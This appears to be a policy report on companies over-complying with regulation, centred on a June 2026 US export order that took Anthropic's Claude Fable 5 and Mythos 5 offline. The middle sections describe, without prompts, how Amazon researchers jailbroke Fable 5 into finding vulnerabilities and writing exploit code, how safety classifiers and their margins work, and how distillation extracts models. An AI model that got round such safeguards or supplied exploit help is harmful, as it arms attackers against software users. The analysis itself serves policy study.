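| Craigslist personals, US | Doubtful reach of "facilitate" | No deadline, law not yet signed | 25 years in prison | Poor, because sex ads were disguised |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Clear about whose data | None | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Good by country |
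| News on Meta, Canada | Fairly clear | Six months | C$15 million per repeat violation | Good, because news links are identifiable |
| Bluesky, Mississippi | Unclear which age checks suffice | Eight days from the final ruling | $10,000 per user | Good by state, partial by age |

Firms that had less time to comply did not generally withdraw more. OpenAI had the least time and came closest to withdrawing only what the order covered. Craigslist and Meta withdrew before the relevant laws took effect, and Craigslist closed even its platonic ads. A tight deadline may still have contributed to Bluesky's withdrawal from Mississippi, but the company stayed out for months after it could have used the age checks it was running in other states.

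The clarity of the law is a somewhat better predictor. The two withdrawals that clearly exceeded what the law required happened under the two vaguest laws. But Nextdoor and Meta stayed in Mississippi despite an unclear law, and Meta removed news from Facebook in Canada even though the law there was clear. The table gives little evidence about the effect of penalties, because they are all large and a prison sentence is hard to compare with a share of turnover.

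The ability to separate users is the best-fitting explanation, at least for how far each withdrawal extended. Every firm except Anthropic limited its withdrawal to something it could already identify: a section of its website, the internet addresses of a country or state, or links to news outlets. None of those firms shut down worldwide. Craigslist could not reliably pick out the sex ads within its personals, and it closed the whole section. OpenAI could recognise Italian addresses, which happened to match the scope of the order. Lutnick's order in June 2026 was based on nationality, which an internet address does not reveal, and Anthropic withdrew its service worldwide.

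But this factor does not explain why a firm withdraws. Meta could identify news links, and that made withdrawal easier. The value of the withdrawn part to the firm seems to matter more. Craigslist kept its other listings, Meta gave up a small share of its feed, and Bluesky stopped serving one small state. An AI company that switches off its best model everywhere would give up far more than any of these firms did, so none of the four cases is a close precedent.

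Four cases are too few to show which cause matters most. Even if each of the four factors in the table could only be high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four. The entries are also judgements, and a lawyer who found FOSTA's intent requirement reassuring would rate the law as clearer. Most importantly, these cases are well known because a firm withdrew. Many more firms faced similar laws and carried on, and any factor common among the withdrawals might be just as common among those firms.

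Firms under the same law have responded differently. In Mississippi, every firm faced the same text, court rulings and fines, yet Bluesky and Dreamwidth left, Nextdoor turned away new users under 18, and the biggest platforms seem to have changed nothing. In Canada, Google paid and Meta did not. Those differences must come from the firms: their size, what they earned from the service, how likely they thought enforcement was, and how much they objected to the law. An unclear law with heavy penalties can make a firm more likely to withdraw, but other firms stayed in both places.

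## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Government letters, company statements and congressional testimony show fairly well what Anthropic and the government each wanted in June 2026, and whether Anthropic could have imposed lighter restrictions.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was open only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the Fable release several times beforehand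 and met no objection.

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to call the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models, according to Fortune. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

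On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The company received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and switched off both models for everyone late that evening. Its less powerful models stayed online.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday, NewsTimes reported. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes them as major US firms and government agencies. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios.

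On 30 June, a third letter, from Lutnick to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence.

### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

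Anthropic considers this a minor bypass. It sets its safety classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous requests near the boundary do not get through. It says Amazon's technique got past the classifiers only within this safety margin. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

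If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of the help described in Amazon's report, because they could get it elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and only on the examples in the report. A technique that gets routine help with one piece of software might get more dangerous help with another. Katie Moussouris provides some outside support. *The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary sympathetic to Anthropic on this point, describes her as the only outside expert known to have seen the report, and says Fable 5 had no advantage over older models in the test.

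Anthropic's statement on the night of the order mentioned "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company did not disclose the exploit code until 30 June. It may not have had all the evidence on the first night, since it complained that officials had described the problem only verbally.

### The request that came first

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June. He wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in *Anthropic 13 June 2026*, 2026). He called this "a reasonable safety request" and said the government had acted reluctantly (quoted in Reece, 2026). Sacks also said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser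 David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

Sacks said he believed all this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. Axios' report of Friday's talks supports his central point that officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered anything. Anthropic does not say in either of its public accounts how it answered them. It may have refused to fix the flaw, or it may have thought that the flaw did not justify a shutdown and that a fix would take time. It had an improved classifier ready by 30 June. Anthropic spent some of the time before then reviewing evidence with the government, but it could hardly have trained and tested the classifier on Friday afternoon. In practice, officials were probably asking it to take Fable 5 down at least for a while.

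The government gave a more formal explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department, S&P Global reported. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That seems inconsistent with Kessler's explanation, but it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and even strong safeguards might be too weak for a model this capable.

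Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute led to the order. Amazon's warning gives his denial some support, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose. But a sincere warning would explain only why officials took an interest in Fable 5, and they could still have chosen such a harsh measure because they disliked the company.

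Friday's talks matter more to the question of over-compliance than the dispute over the flaw does. Officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, Anthropic had declined, and hours later they sent an order that had the same result. The order did not forbid American users to use Fable 5, but they lost access too. Officials had wanted the model offline for them as well, so their loss is hard to attribute to excessive caution by Anthropic.

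The same argument is weaker for Mythos 5. Sacks complained about the consumer model, and the government restored access for selected American organisations first.

### The legal basis and the Legion lawsuit

Lutnick relied on the regulation on military-intelligence uses, section 744.22, and on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department had never before used that provision against a commercially available AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

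Neither power fits the order well. Harvard Law Review points out that Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, but Lutnick restricted foreign nationals from every country and did not say what military-intelligence use the models made possible. The 2018 Act also has its own procedure for identifying emerging technology. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the Act requires. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same review by other departments as licences. His answer explains how his bureau normally handles these letters, but it does not settle whether the Act required more in this case.

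The larger dispute is about what Lutnick had controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities.

The order might cover the model's weights, the billions of numbers that someone would need to run a copy. This reading is the easiest to defend, because the weights are plainly technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so the order would restrict some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost nobody else. Rozenshtein notes that it might even deny access to researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

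The order might instead cover dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could count as technology. But Lutnick named only the two models in his letter, and did not identify any kind of answer or controlled item.

On the broadest reading, the order covers any use of the models by a foreign national. The government could defend this as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

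Commerce could also argue that using a model gives away the technology inside it. A foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has warned about Chinese firms doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, which is difficult but possible. The deemed-export rule excludes object code despite that possibility, so it would be odd for the rule to cover a chat with a model because distillation is possible. This objection is a good one for foreign nationals inside the United States, but it is weaker for users abroad, because their access does not depend on the deemed-export rule.

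A court might have settled some of this in the case that Legion LegalTech filed on 23 June. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Legion as an American company with Canadian developers. According to *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that it needed the model to build and run its own platform, and that the order went beyond the export control and emergency powers statutes. It asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside.

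Legion dropped the lawsuit after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of the company's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left open both that question and whether remote use of a model is an export, so another AI company that receives such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty as Anthropic did.

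### Ways to restrict less

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not itself require a general shutdown. Anthropic says it shut off access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This claim concerns the evening of 12 June and does not address what the company could have done by the following week.

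| Option | Barred people who could still get in | Lawful users shut out | Ready that evening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block foreign internet addresses | Foreign nationals in the US, and people abroad using a VPN | Americans abroad | Probably |
| Ask users to declare their status | Anyone willing to lie | Few | Probably |
| Check identity documents | People with forged or borrowed documents | People without suitable documents | No |
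| Serve only verified US businesses | Foreign staff, and outsiders using the businesses' software | Individuals and unverified firms | Only for a few known customers |
| Disable security-related functions | All foreign users, for everything else | People doing lawful security work | Perhaps in a crude form |

Blocking foreign addresses would have been the easiest option. A location block had worked for the Italian order against ChatGPT, but Lutnick's order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. If foreign nationals made up 5 per cent of a million users with American addresses, Anthropic would still have been serving 50,000 people whom the order barred.

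In the earlier model of a firm's incentives, with a $20 margin and the real maximum fine, a firm that expects every violation to be punished can tolerate only about 1 barred user in 18,700. If the government catches one violation in 1,000, the firm can tolerate about 1 in 19, and the location block becomes just good enough. An ordinary exporter might therefore have risked relying on the block, but a company that the commerce secretary had just threatened with prosecution had much less reason to.

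Adding a question about citizenship or residence status would help, but not enough. If nine in ten foreign nationals answer truthfully and leave, 5,000 remain among 955,000 users, or 1 in 191. Those 5,000 would include anyone determined to get in for a bad purpose, while honest students and engineers would lose access. A declaration has some legal value because breaking an export order is a crime only if it is wilful, and a firm whose users had lied to it could argue that its violation was not. It could still face civil fines.

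Checking identity documents could reduce mistakes much further. In the same example, a check that misses 1 foreign national in 1,000 lets in 50 people among 950,050 users, or 1 in 19,001. That is just inside the limit, but the expected fine of $19.71 per user leaves only 29 cents of the $20 margin to pay for the check. The firm would also need to accept proof of permanent residence or protected status. Many Americans have no passport, and an ordinary driving licence would not prove citizenship, since American states issue licences to foreigners too.

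Anthropic could not have set up such a system in an evening. It ended up having two and a half weeks, but *Redeploying Fable 5* describes work on a new classifier and on agreements with the government, and does not mention any on checking nationality. The company had called the order a misunderstanding and expected to restore access soon, so it made sense to focus on ending the restriction. Still, the later part of the shutdown reflects that choice as well as what Anthropic could not do on the first night.

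Serving only American businesses would have replaced millions of checks with far fewer contracts. Each business could promise to keep foreign employees off the models, but if it broke that promise, Anthropic would still have supplied a barred person. Customers' software could also pass along requests from people neither company had checked. Many customers could not easily make the promise at all. Legion's own developers, for example, were Canadian. Trump's February instruction had also put Anthropic's models off limits to federal agencies, which would otherwise have been among the easiest customers to vet.

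This option looks most practical for Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen the model's few users itself, and security teams at some American partners could probably have blocked foreign colleagues' access within days. Anthropic did not explain in either of its accounts why it did not try this. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. If Anthropic over-complied, it most likely did so by not restoring Mythos 5 to even a few American partners before that letter.

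The Mythos 5 delay is also the closest thing to evidence that the shutdown was a tactic. Reddie mentions that cutting off access may have served a political purpose as well as a legal one, and a company using the shutdown to build pressure would want it to affect its American customers. But caution explains the delay at least as well, because restoring access for a handful of partners would have gained Anthropic little, and a mistake with the less restricted model could have ended its negotiations with the government.

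On Friday afternoon, Anthropic could have blocked a wide range of security work in Fable 5 and offered that to officials as a temporary fix. This would have seriously hampered defenders, but other users could have carried on. Once Lutnick's letter arrived, blocking security work was no longer enough, because the letter restricted all use of the model by foreign nationals, including a Canadian's request for a recipe.

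Anthropic could also have taken the narrowest legal reading of the order, keeping the weights from its foreign employees while continuing to serve everyone. This position was legally defensible, but if a court had rejected it, the company would have violated the order for every foreign user it had served, after a direct warning. Its actual choice was much safer, and it could still argue later that the government had lacked the power to restrict access.

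### How much vagueness explains

Lutnick's letter was clear about whom it covered. Under the regulations, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A few people's status might be hard to work out, but Anthropic's difficulty was that it did not know its users' status.

The letter was less clear about what Anthropic could not do. In the passage NewsTimes quotes, Lutnick required a licence for "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models. The phrase "suspend all access" comes from Anthropic's statement. The company may therefore have read a restriction on exporting the models as a restriction on using them, which would be a typical example of over-compliance with an unclear order.

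The government's later conduct suggests that Anthropic had understood the order as the government meant it. Two weeks after the shutdown, Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5, which would have been unnecessary if he thought remote use required no licence. An order that stated his meaning more clearly would have produced the same shutdown, unless officials had been willing to restrict less or the clearer wording had made them realise that they lacked the power to restrict remote use.

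Lutnick also gave no reasons in writing. Anthropic had some idea of the government's concern, because officials had spoken to it and it had seen a demonstration of the bypass, and this was enough to start on a classifier. But without a written explanation, Anthropic was unsure whether a better classifier would satisfy the government.

The order was least clear about how the restriction could end. The letter set no standard for Anthropic to meet and stayed in force until the bureau replaced it with another. Sacks said that fixing the jailbreak would be enough. Willison quotes a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that, short of making the models impossible to jailbreak, ending the restriction might depend on "an attitude fix". A company can train a classifier to block one technique, but nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak,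 and whether a company's attitude has improved depends on who is judging.

Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which also caused more false alarms. It had also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a large amount of computing power for their research. It is impossible to tell which of these persuaded Lutnick. A clear test for lifting the order might have shortened the shutdown, because Anthropic would have known what to work on first, but it would not have made the shutdown narrower.

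The order's other features explain its extent better. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that covering foreigners inside the United States made it very hard to serve even American users, because Anthropic would have to verify who they were. He added that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because it was concerned about the effect on American business. With that exemption, Anthropic could have blocked foreign addresses and kept the models available in the United States. People in Canada would still have lost access, but only because the order barred them.

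Missing nationality data mattered just as much, since with reliable records Anthropic could have kept serving Americans that same evening. Either change alone would have kept most American users online, but removing the vagueness would not have.

The next factor is the deadline of a few hours. With a month's notice, Anthropic could probably have kept part of the service running, because it would have had time to build identity checks and sign agreements with business customers. Both sides could also have discussed the classifier before anyone lost access. But the deadline cannot explain why American users were still offline after two weeks. The lack of identity checks, the severe penalties and the hope of a settlement explain more of that delay.

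These are judgements about what would have happened under a different order, so they can't be tested. They are consistent with the withdrawals by Craigslist, OpenAI, Meta and Bluesky, where each firm's ability to distinguish between users or functions best explained how far it withdrew.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government handled the next powerful model differently. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the national cyber director's office, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

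OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a preview to about 20 companies and said it planned a broad release in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company described its decision as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with the order against Anthropic.

OpenAI's internal description of the arrangement gives the government much more control than its public one. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

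OpenAI could easily comply with the request. It had a list of exactly which companies to admit, so it did not need to know anyone's citizenship. Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5, written the day the preview began, worked in much the same way. OpenAI also had no existing GPT-5.6 users to cut off, so nobody's software stopped working, and it hoped to make most of the lost sales a few weeks later.

A list that is simple to follow can still shut out almost everyone. Lutnick's first letter left American citizens free, in principle, to use Fable 5, while the GPT-5.6 preview excluded nearly everyone, American or foreign. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users and defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default.

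Within two weeks, officials also sought limits on a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. This suggests a wider concern about what these models can do, and weakens the suspicion that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. However, officials asked OpenAI before the launch and did not publicly threaten it with prosecution. The difference may reflect better relations with OpenAI, or officials may have learned from the disruption they caused on 12 June.

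OpenAI may fit the definition of over-compliance better than Anthropic does. It held GPT-5.6 back though no law or order required it to, two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that declined a request. OpenAI said that cooperating was the surest way to a broad release, and it also used the preview to test its safeguards, so fear of an order may not have been its main motive. But a company that voluntarily restricts a model to avoid a formal restriction has gone further than the law requires, even if it has done exactly what officials asked.

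## Harm to security defenders and ordinary users

When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, it objected that such restrictions keep the best tools from defenders, the people who find and fix security flaws. Security specialists had already made the same complaint about the June order against Anthropic. A restriction aimed at hackers can easily block defenders too, because both start by looking for security flaws.

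### Finding a flaw in order to fix it

Suppose a photo viewer crashes whenever a file lists the wrong size for its image. A defender who suspects this makes a proof of concept, a small file that triggers the crash. She can use it to show the viewer's developer that the flaw is real, and later to test whether the repair worked. An attacker needs the same file, but develops it further until he can use the crash to run his own commands on other people's computers.

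Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, attributed the White House's alarm to Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept. He said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack on their own.

A safety classifier usually can't determine from a request what the person will do with the answer. Anthropic treats looking for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and building a chain of exploits as harmful, and it set Fable 5's classifiers to block both, plus a wide safety margin. That margin may include a programmer's question about why her code crashes, but not a student's question about French history. Extra caution therefore affects defenders before it affects most other users.

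The later steps of an attack are easier to distinguish from repair work than finding flaws is. Few people fixing a photo viewer need to move unnoticed through someone else's network, although companies do hire testers to do this to their own systems. Restricting those later steps would not hinder most defenders, but restricting the search for flaws would.

### Hidden domain-owner records

The best measurements of how over-compliance affects defenders concern domain names. WHOIS is a public directory of who registered each internet domain, and investigators use it to connect one criminal website to others. Someone planning to steal bank passwords may register hundreds of domains with the same email address. An investigator who finds one of these domains can search for that address and block the rest before the criminal uses them.

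The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law behind Italy's later order against ChatGPT, took effect on 25 May 2018. Only a week earlier, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, had published its WHOIS instructions for the registries that run endings such as .com and the registrars that sell individual names. These firms had to hide the personal details that the law protected, but they could also hide everyone else's.

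In *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, Lu, Liu and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion records from 2018 and 2019. Firms that hide records in bulk usually fill them with the same standard text, so software can detect the change by looking for records that have become nearly identical. Over 85 per cent of the large registries and registrars were hiding European records at scale, and over 60 per cent did the same with records from outside the European Economic Area.

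Lu and colleagues also discussed the reasons with ICANN staff and a few registrars, and concluded that vague instructions and short notice had pushed many firms to hide every record as the safest course. This is some of the best support for the claim about vague and urgent orders, though it comes from only a few conversations. Missing data is a weaker explanation here than it was for Anthropic, because about 87 per cent of the records still showed the owner's country, and firms could have used that field to treat most non-European records differently.

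However, a customer's country alone does not determine whether GDPR applies. The law also covers people outside the EU if a firm processes their data there, and it protects people but not companies. Registrars could not be sure that customers had described themselves accurately.

Short notice cannot explain why contact data stayed hidden. *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (Aaron, Chapin and colleagues, 2021) drew a random sample of 3,000 domains in October 2020, more than two years after the law took effect, and compared their records with the situation before the law.

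| Public record | Before GDPR | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the actual owner | 75.7% | 13.5% |
| Shows a privacy service instead of the owner | 24.3% | 29.2% |
| Registry or registrar has hidden the details | None | 57.3% |

Aaron and colleagues estimated that only about 11.5 per cent of domains belonged to individuals whom GDPR protects, so the firms had hidden roughly five times as much as necessary. The true excess may be smaller, because a company's record can contain an employee's name and telephone number, which are personal data too. The study's sponsors included Microsoft, Facebook and other organisations with an interest in open records, though the researchers say the sponsors did not influence the design or findings. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method and far more data.

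Incentives explain the continued withholding better than the deadline does. A registrar earns almost nothing by publishing a customer's telephone number, and it risks a large fine if the law protects that customer. A website operator deciding whether to keep a stranger's comment faces much the same incentives. Even so, some registrars kept publishing the details of customers the law did not cover.

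### What investigators lost

About four months after the change, two industry groups surveyed investigators: the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) and M3AAWG, which fights spam and malware. *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (Piscitello, 2018) reports that 66 per cent of the 327 respondents had found no effective replacement for the hidden data and now responded to threats too slowly by their own standards. Only 4 per cent said their investigations were unaffected.

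Investigators could ask a registrar to reveal a hidden record, but about half the respondents did not know how. One respondent sent requests about 20 malicious domains. Eighteen got no reply, one got the data after six weeks, and one got a demand for an official letter. Many attacks do most of their damage within hours, so even a successful request often came too late.

The survey probably overstates how common these problems were. The invitation went to between 2,500 and 5,000 people, of whom 7 to 13 per cent replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to answer. Piscitello gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, but that assumes a random sample. Still, even if nobody else was affected, the respondents who reported serious delays would make up 4 to 9 per cent of everyone invited, which is a substantial number of investigators.

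A second survey suggested that the problems had lasted. Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson (2021), in *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS*, report that 71 per cent of 277 respondents were taking too long to deal with threats, up from 66 per cent in 2018. The small rise means little, because a quarter of the respondents worked in law or intellectual property, a much larger share than in 2018.

In the 2021 survey, two thirds of respondents said they had become worse at detecting malicious domains. Defenders could partly adapt because WHOIS is only one of their tools, and for malicious activity in general, 41 per cent said they had become worse and 25 per cent said they had become better. Many respondents had seen more abuse online, but Weissinger and colleagues do not claim that hidden records caused the increase. The surveys are therefore good evidence that investigators' work became slower and harder,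 but weak evidence that more people fell victim to crime as a result.

Some of the people harmed had nothing to do with the law or the investigations. In the 2018 survey, 38 per cent of respondents said they were blocking more broadly, for example by cutting off every domain with a particular ending. One explained that if investigators could not verify that a domain's owner was innocent, a spam complaint stood, and the owner might lose the website's hosting. Registrars had hidden too much because they were unsure whom the law protected, and defenders who could no longer see who owned a domain then blocked too much.

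Marby (2021), then ICANN's chief executive, replied to the two industry groups that the policy had preserved as much of WHOIS as possible by moving most personal data to restricted access. Investigators' main complaint was that the restricted access did not work. Weissinger and colleagues cite the company AppDetex, which sent more than 4,500 requests over six months and got owners' details for only 10 per cent of them.

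Over-compliance also benefited domain owners outside Europe, who gained protection from spammers and stalkers that GDPR had not given them. The Internet Governance Project, which studies how ICANN makes policy, points out that the old system let anyone in the world look up an owner's email address and telephone number without having to justify it. The owners' gains should be weighed against investigators' losses, but Anthropic's shutdown brought ordinary users no similar benefit.

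### The Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software"

Export controls had threatened defensive work before 2026. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes legal safety for security researchers, describes what followed.

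In 2015 the US Commerce Department published draft rules to implement the new control. They were broad enough to cover the exploit code and testing tools that defenders use every day. An American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed an export licence to send the company a working demonstration. Google, Facebook and other companies objected that the rules would hinder authorised test attacks, the sharing of information about threats, and bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

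Commerce did not adopt the draft as written. About four years after introducing the control, Wassenaar members agreed to exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to security incidents. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, helped the US government negotiate the exemptions.

The US draft never took effect, so the American episode is mainly evidence of what companies feared. Elsewhere the control was already in force, and in 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, because it was difficult to get licences in time. The contest's organisers passed winning exploits to manufacturers so they could fix the flaws, so the withdrawal was a loss to defence, though it is only one case.

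The exemptions show that negotiators can protect defensive work by describing its purpose. That works well when a researcher sends a report to a known manufacturer. An AI company would find this approach harder to apply, because a user can call any request defensive and the company can do little to check.

### The open letter and AI Village

On 14 June, two days after Anthropic switched off its models, a group led by Stamos published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios. Within days, more than 130 cybersecurity executives had signed, according to Risky Bulletin's *China arrests members of Silver Fox cybercrime group*. They included Moussouris and Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos.

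*Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They also wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many of them regularly used other models for this work. These arguments weaken each other. If other models are nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders also lost less than the letter suggests.

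AI Village, which has run public tests of AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped draft the letter and describes the harm more specifically in a 2026 paper. *On Fable and Export Controls* argues that attackers now exploit newly reported flaws ever sooner, and that independent open-source developers rely on AI coding agents to repair them in time. Many of these developers are not US citizens, so the order itself excluded them. American developers lost access only because Anthropic shut everyone off.

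AI Village also accepts that Lutnick had reason to worry, because determined attackers can get past a model's safeguards. But it argues that this is true of every large language model, so no one could consistently demand perfect resistance. This makes its statement more persuasive than the letter's claim that there was no real risk.

Both documents are predictions by people who know the work well. The organisers wrote the letter two days into the shutdown, before anyone could have measured its effects, and collected signatures from people who agreed with them. Some signatories worked for security companies, which have a commercial interest in access to good models. Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report, signed the letter and took part in the Wassenaar talks, so all three reflect the judgement of one expert.

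### What 18 days without the models cost

No measurement comparable to the WHOIS surveys exists for the June shutdown. In its account of the redeployment, Anthropic thanks users for bearing with the disruption but does not count delayed fixes or lost work, for Glasswing partners or anyone else. AI Village does not name a project that repaired a flaw late. The size of the loss therefore has to be inferred by comparing what people could do before the shutdown with what they could still use during it.

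Losing Fable 5 probably mattered little for openly security-related work. Anthropic said at launch that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead when the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, and Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout. The letter mentions that security specialists joked about Fable's strict safeguards on launch day. Defenders lost more in ordinary programming, such as rewriting a faulty part of a program, where Fable 5 could help without triggering a classifier.

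Glasswing partners lost a more capable tool, because Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. But they had been using it for only three days. Anthropic had described it as comparable to or somewhat stronger than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, so a partner that could switch back would mainly have lost Mythos 5's lower price.

For some partners, the interruption may have lasted longer than 18 days. On 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the order, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more American and foreign members of the programme. Any delay after that date was no longer due to the export order.

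Defenders may have been held back more by fixing flaws than by finding them. That June, Risky Bulletin reported that the 11 companies in Athena, a project that uses leading AI models to secure open-source software, had found more than 20,000 vulnerabilities but produced just over 2,000 patches. One patch can fix several flaws, but the gap still suggests a large backlog. A team with thousands of known flaws to fix can keep working for 18 days without finding more. The outage would harm it more if it relied on the missing model to write patches.

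Ordinary users lost a powerful tool, but many could wait for it. Stripe, a payments company with early access, reported that Fable 5 made a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A company that planned the same job for mid-June could have waited for the model to return and still finished weeks ahead of a team working by hand. Someone repairing a flaw that criminals were already exploiting could not wait, which is the best reason to think defenders suffered more than other users.

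Anthropic had included Fable 5 in several paid plans at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June, but subscribers lost ten of those 14 days to the shutdown. When the model came back, those plans included it for another seven days, and subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on it.

The estimate that Italian developers' output fell by 8.7 per cent after the ChatGPT ban is a poor guide to the harm in June. Italians had fewer good alternatives in 2023 and had been using ChatGPT at work for months, while most users had known Fable 5 for three days.

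The letter's signatories also feared a slower harm, in which foreign companies stop buying American AI services that can disappear overnight. A company might reasonably do so even though the models came back, since it now knows that access can be interrupted. Measuring this would require figures on contracts that customers cancelled or never signed.

### False alarms after the return

Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and promised to refine it. The company did not say how many more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the admission but gives no figure either.

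The only baseline is from the launch, when Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cybersecurity, and it includes requests that the company was right to stop.

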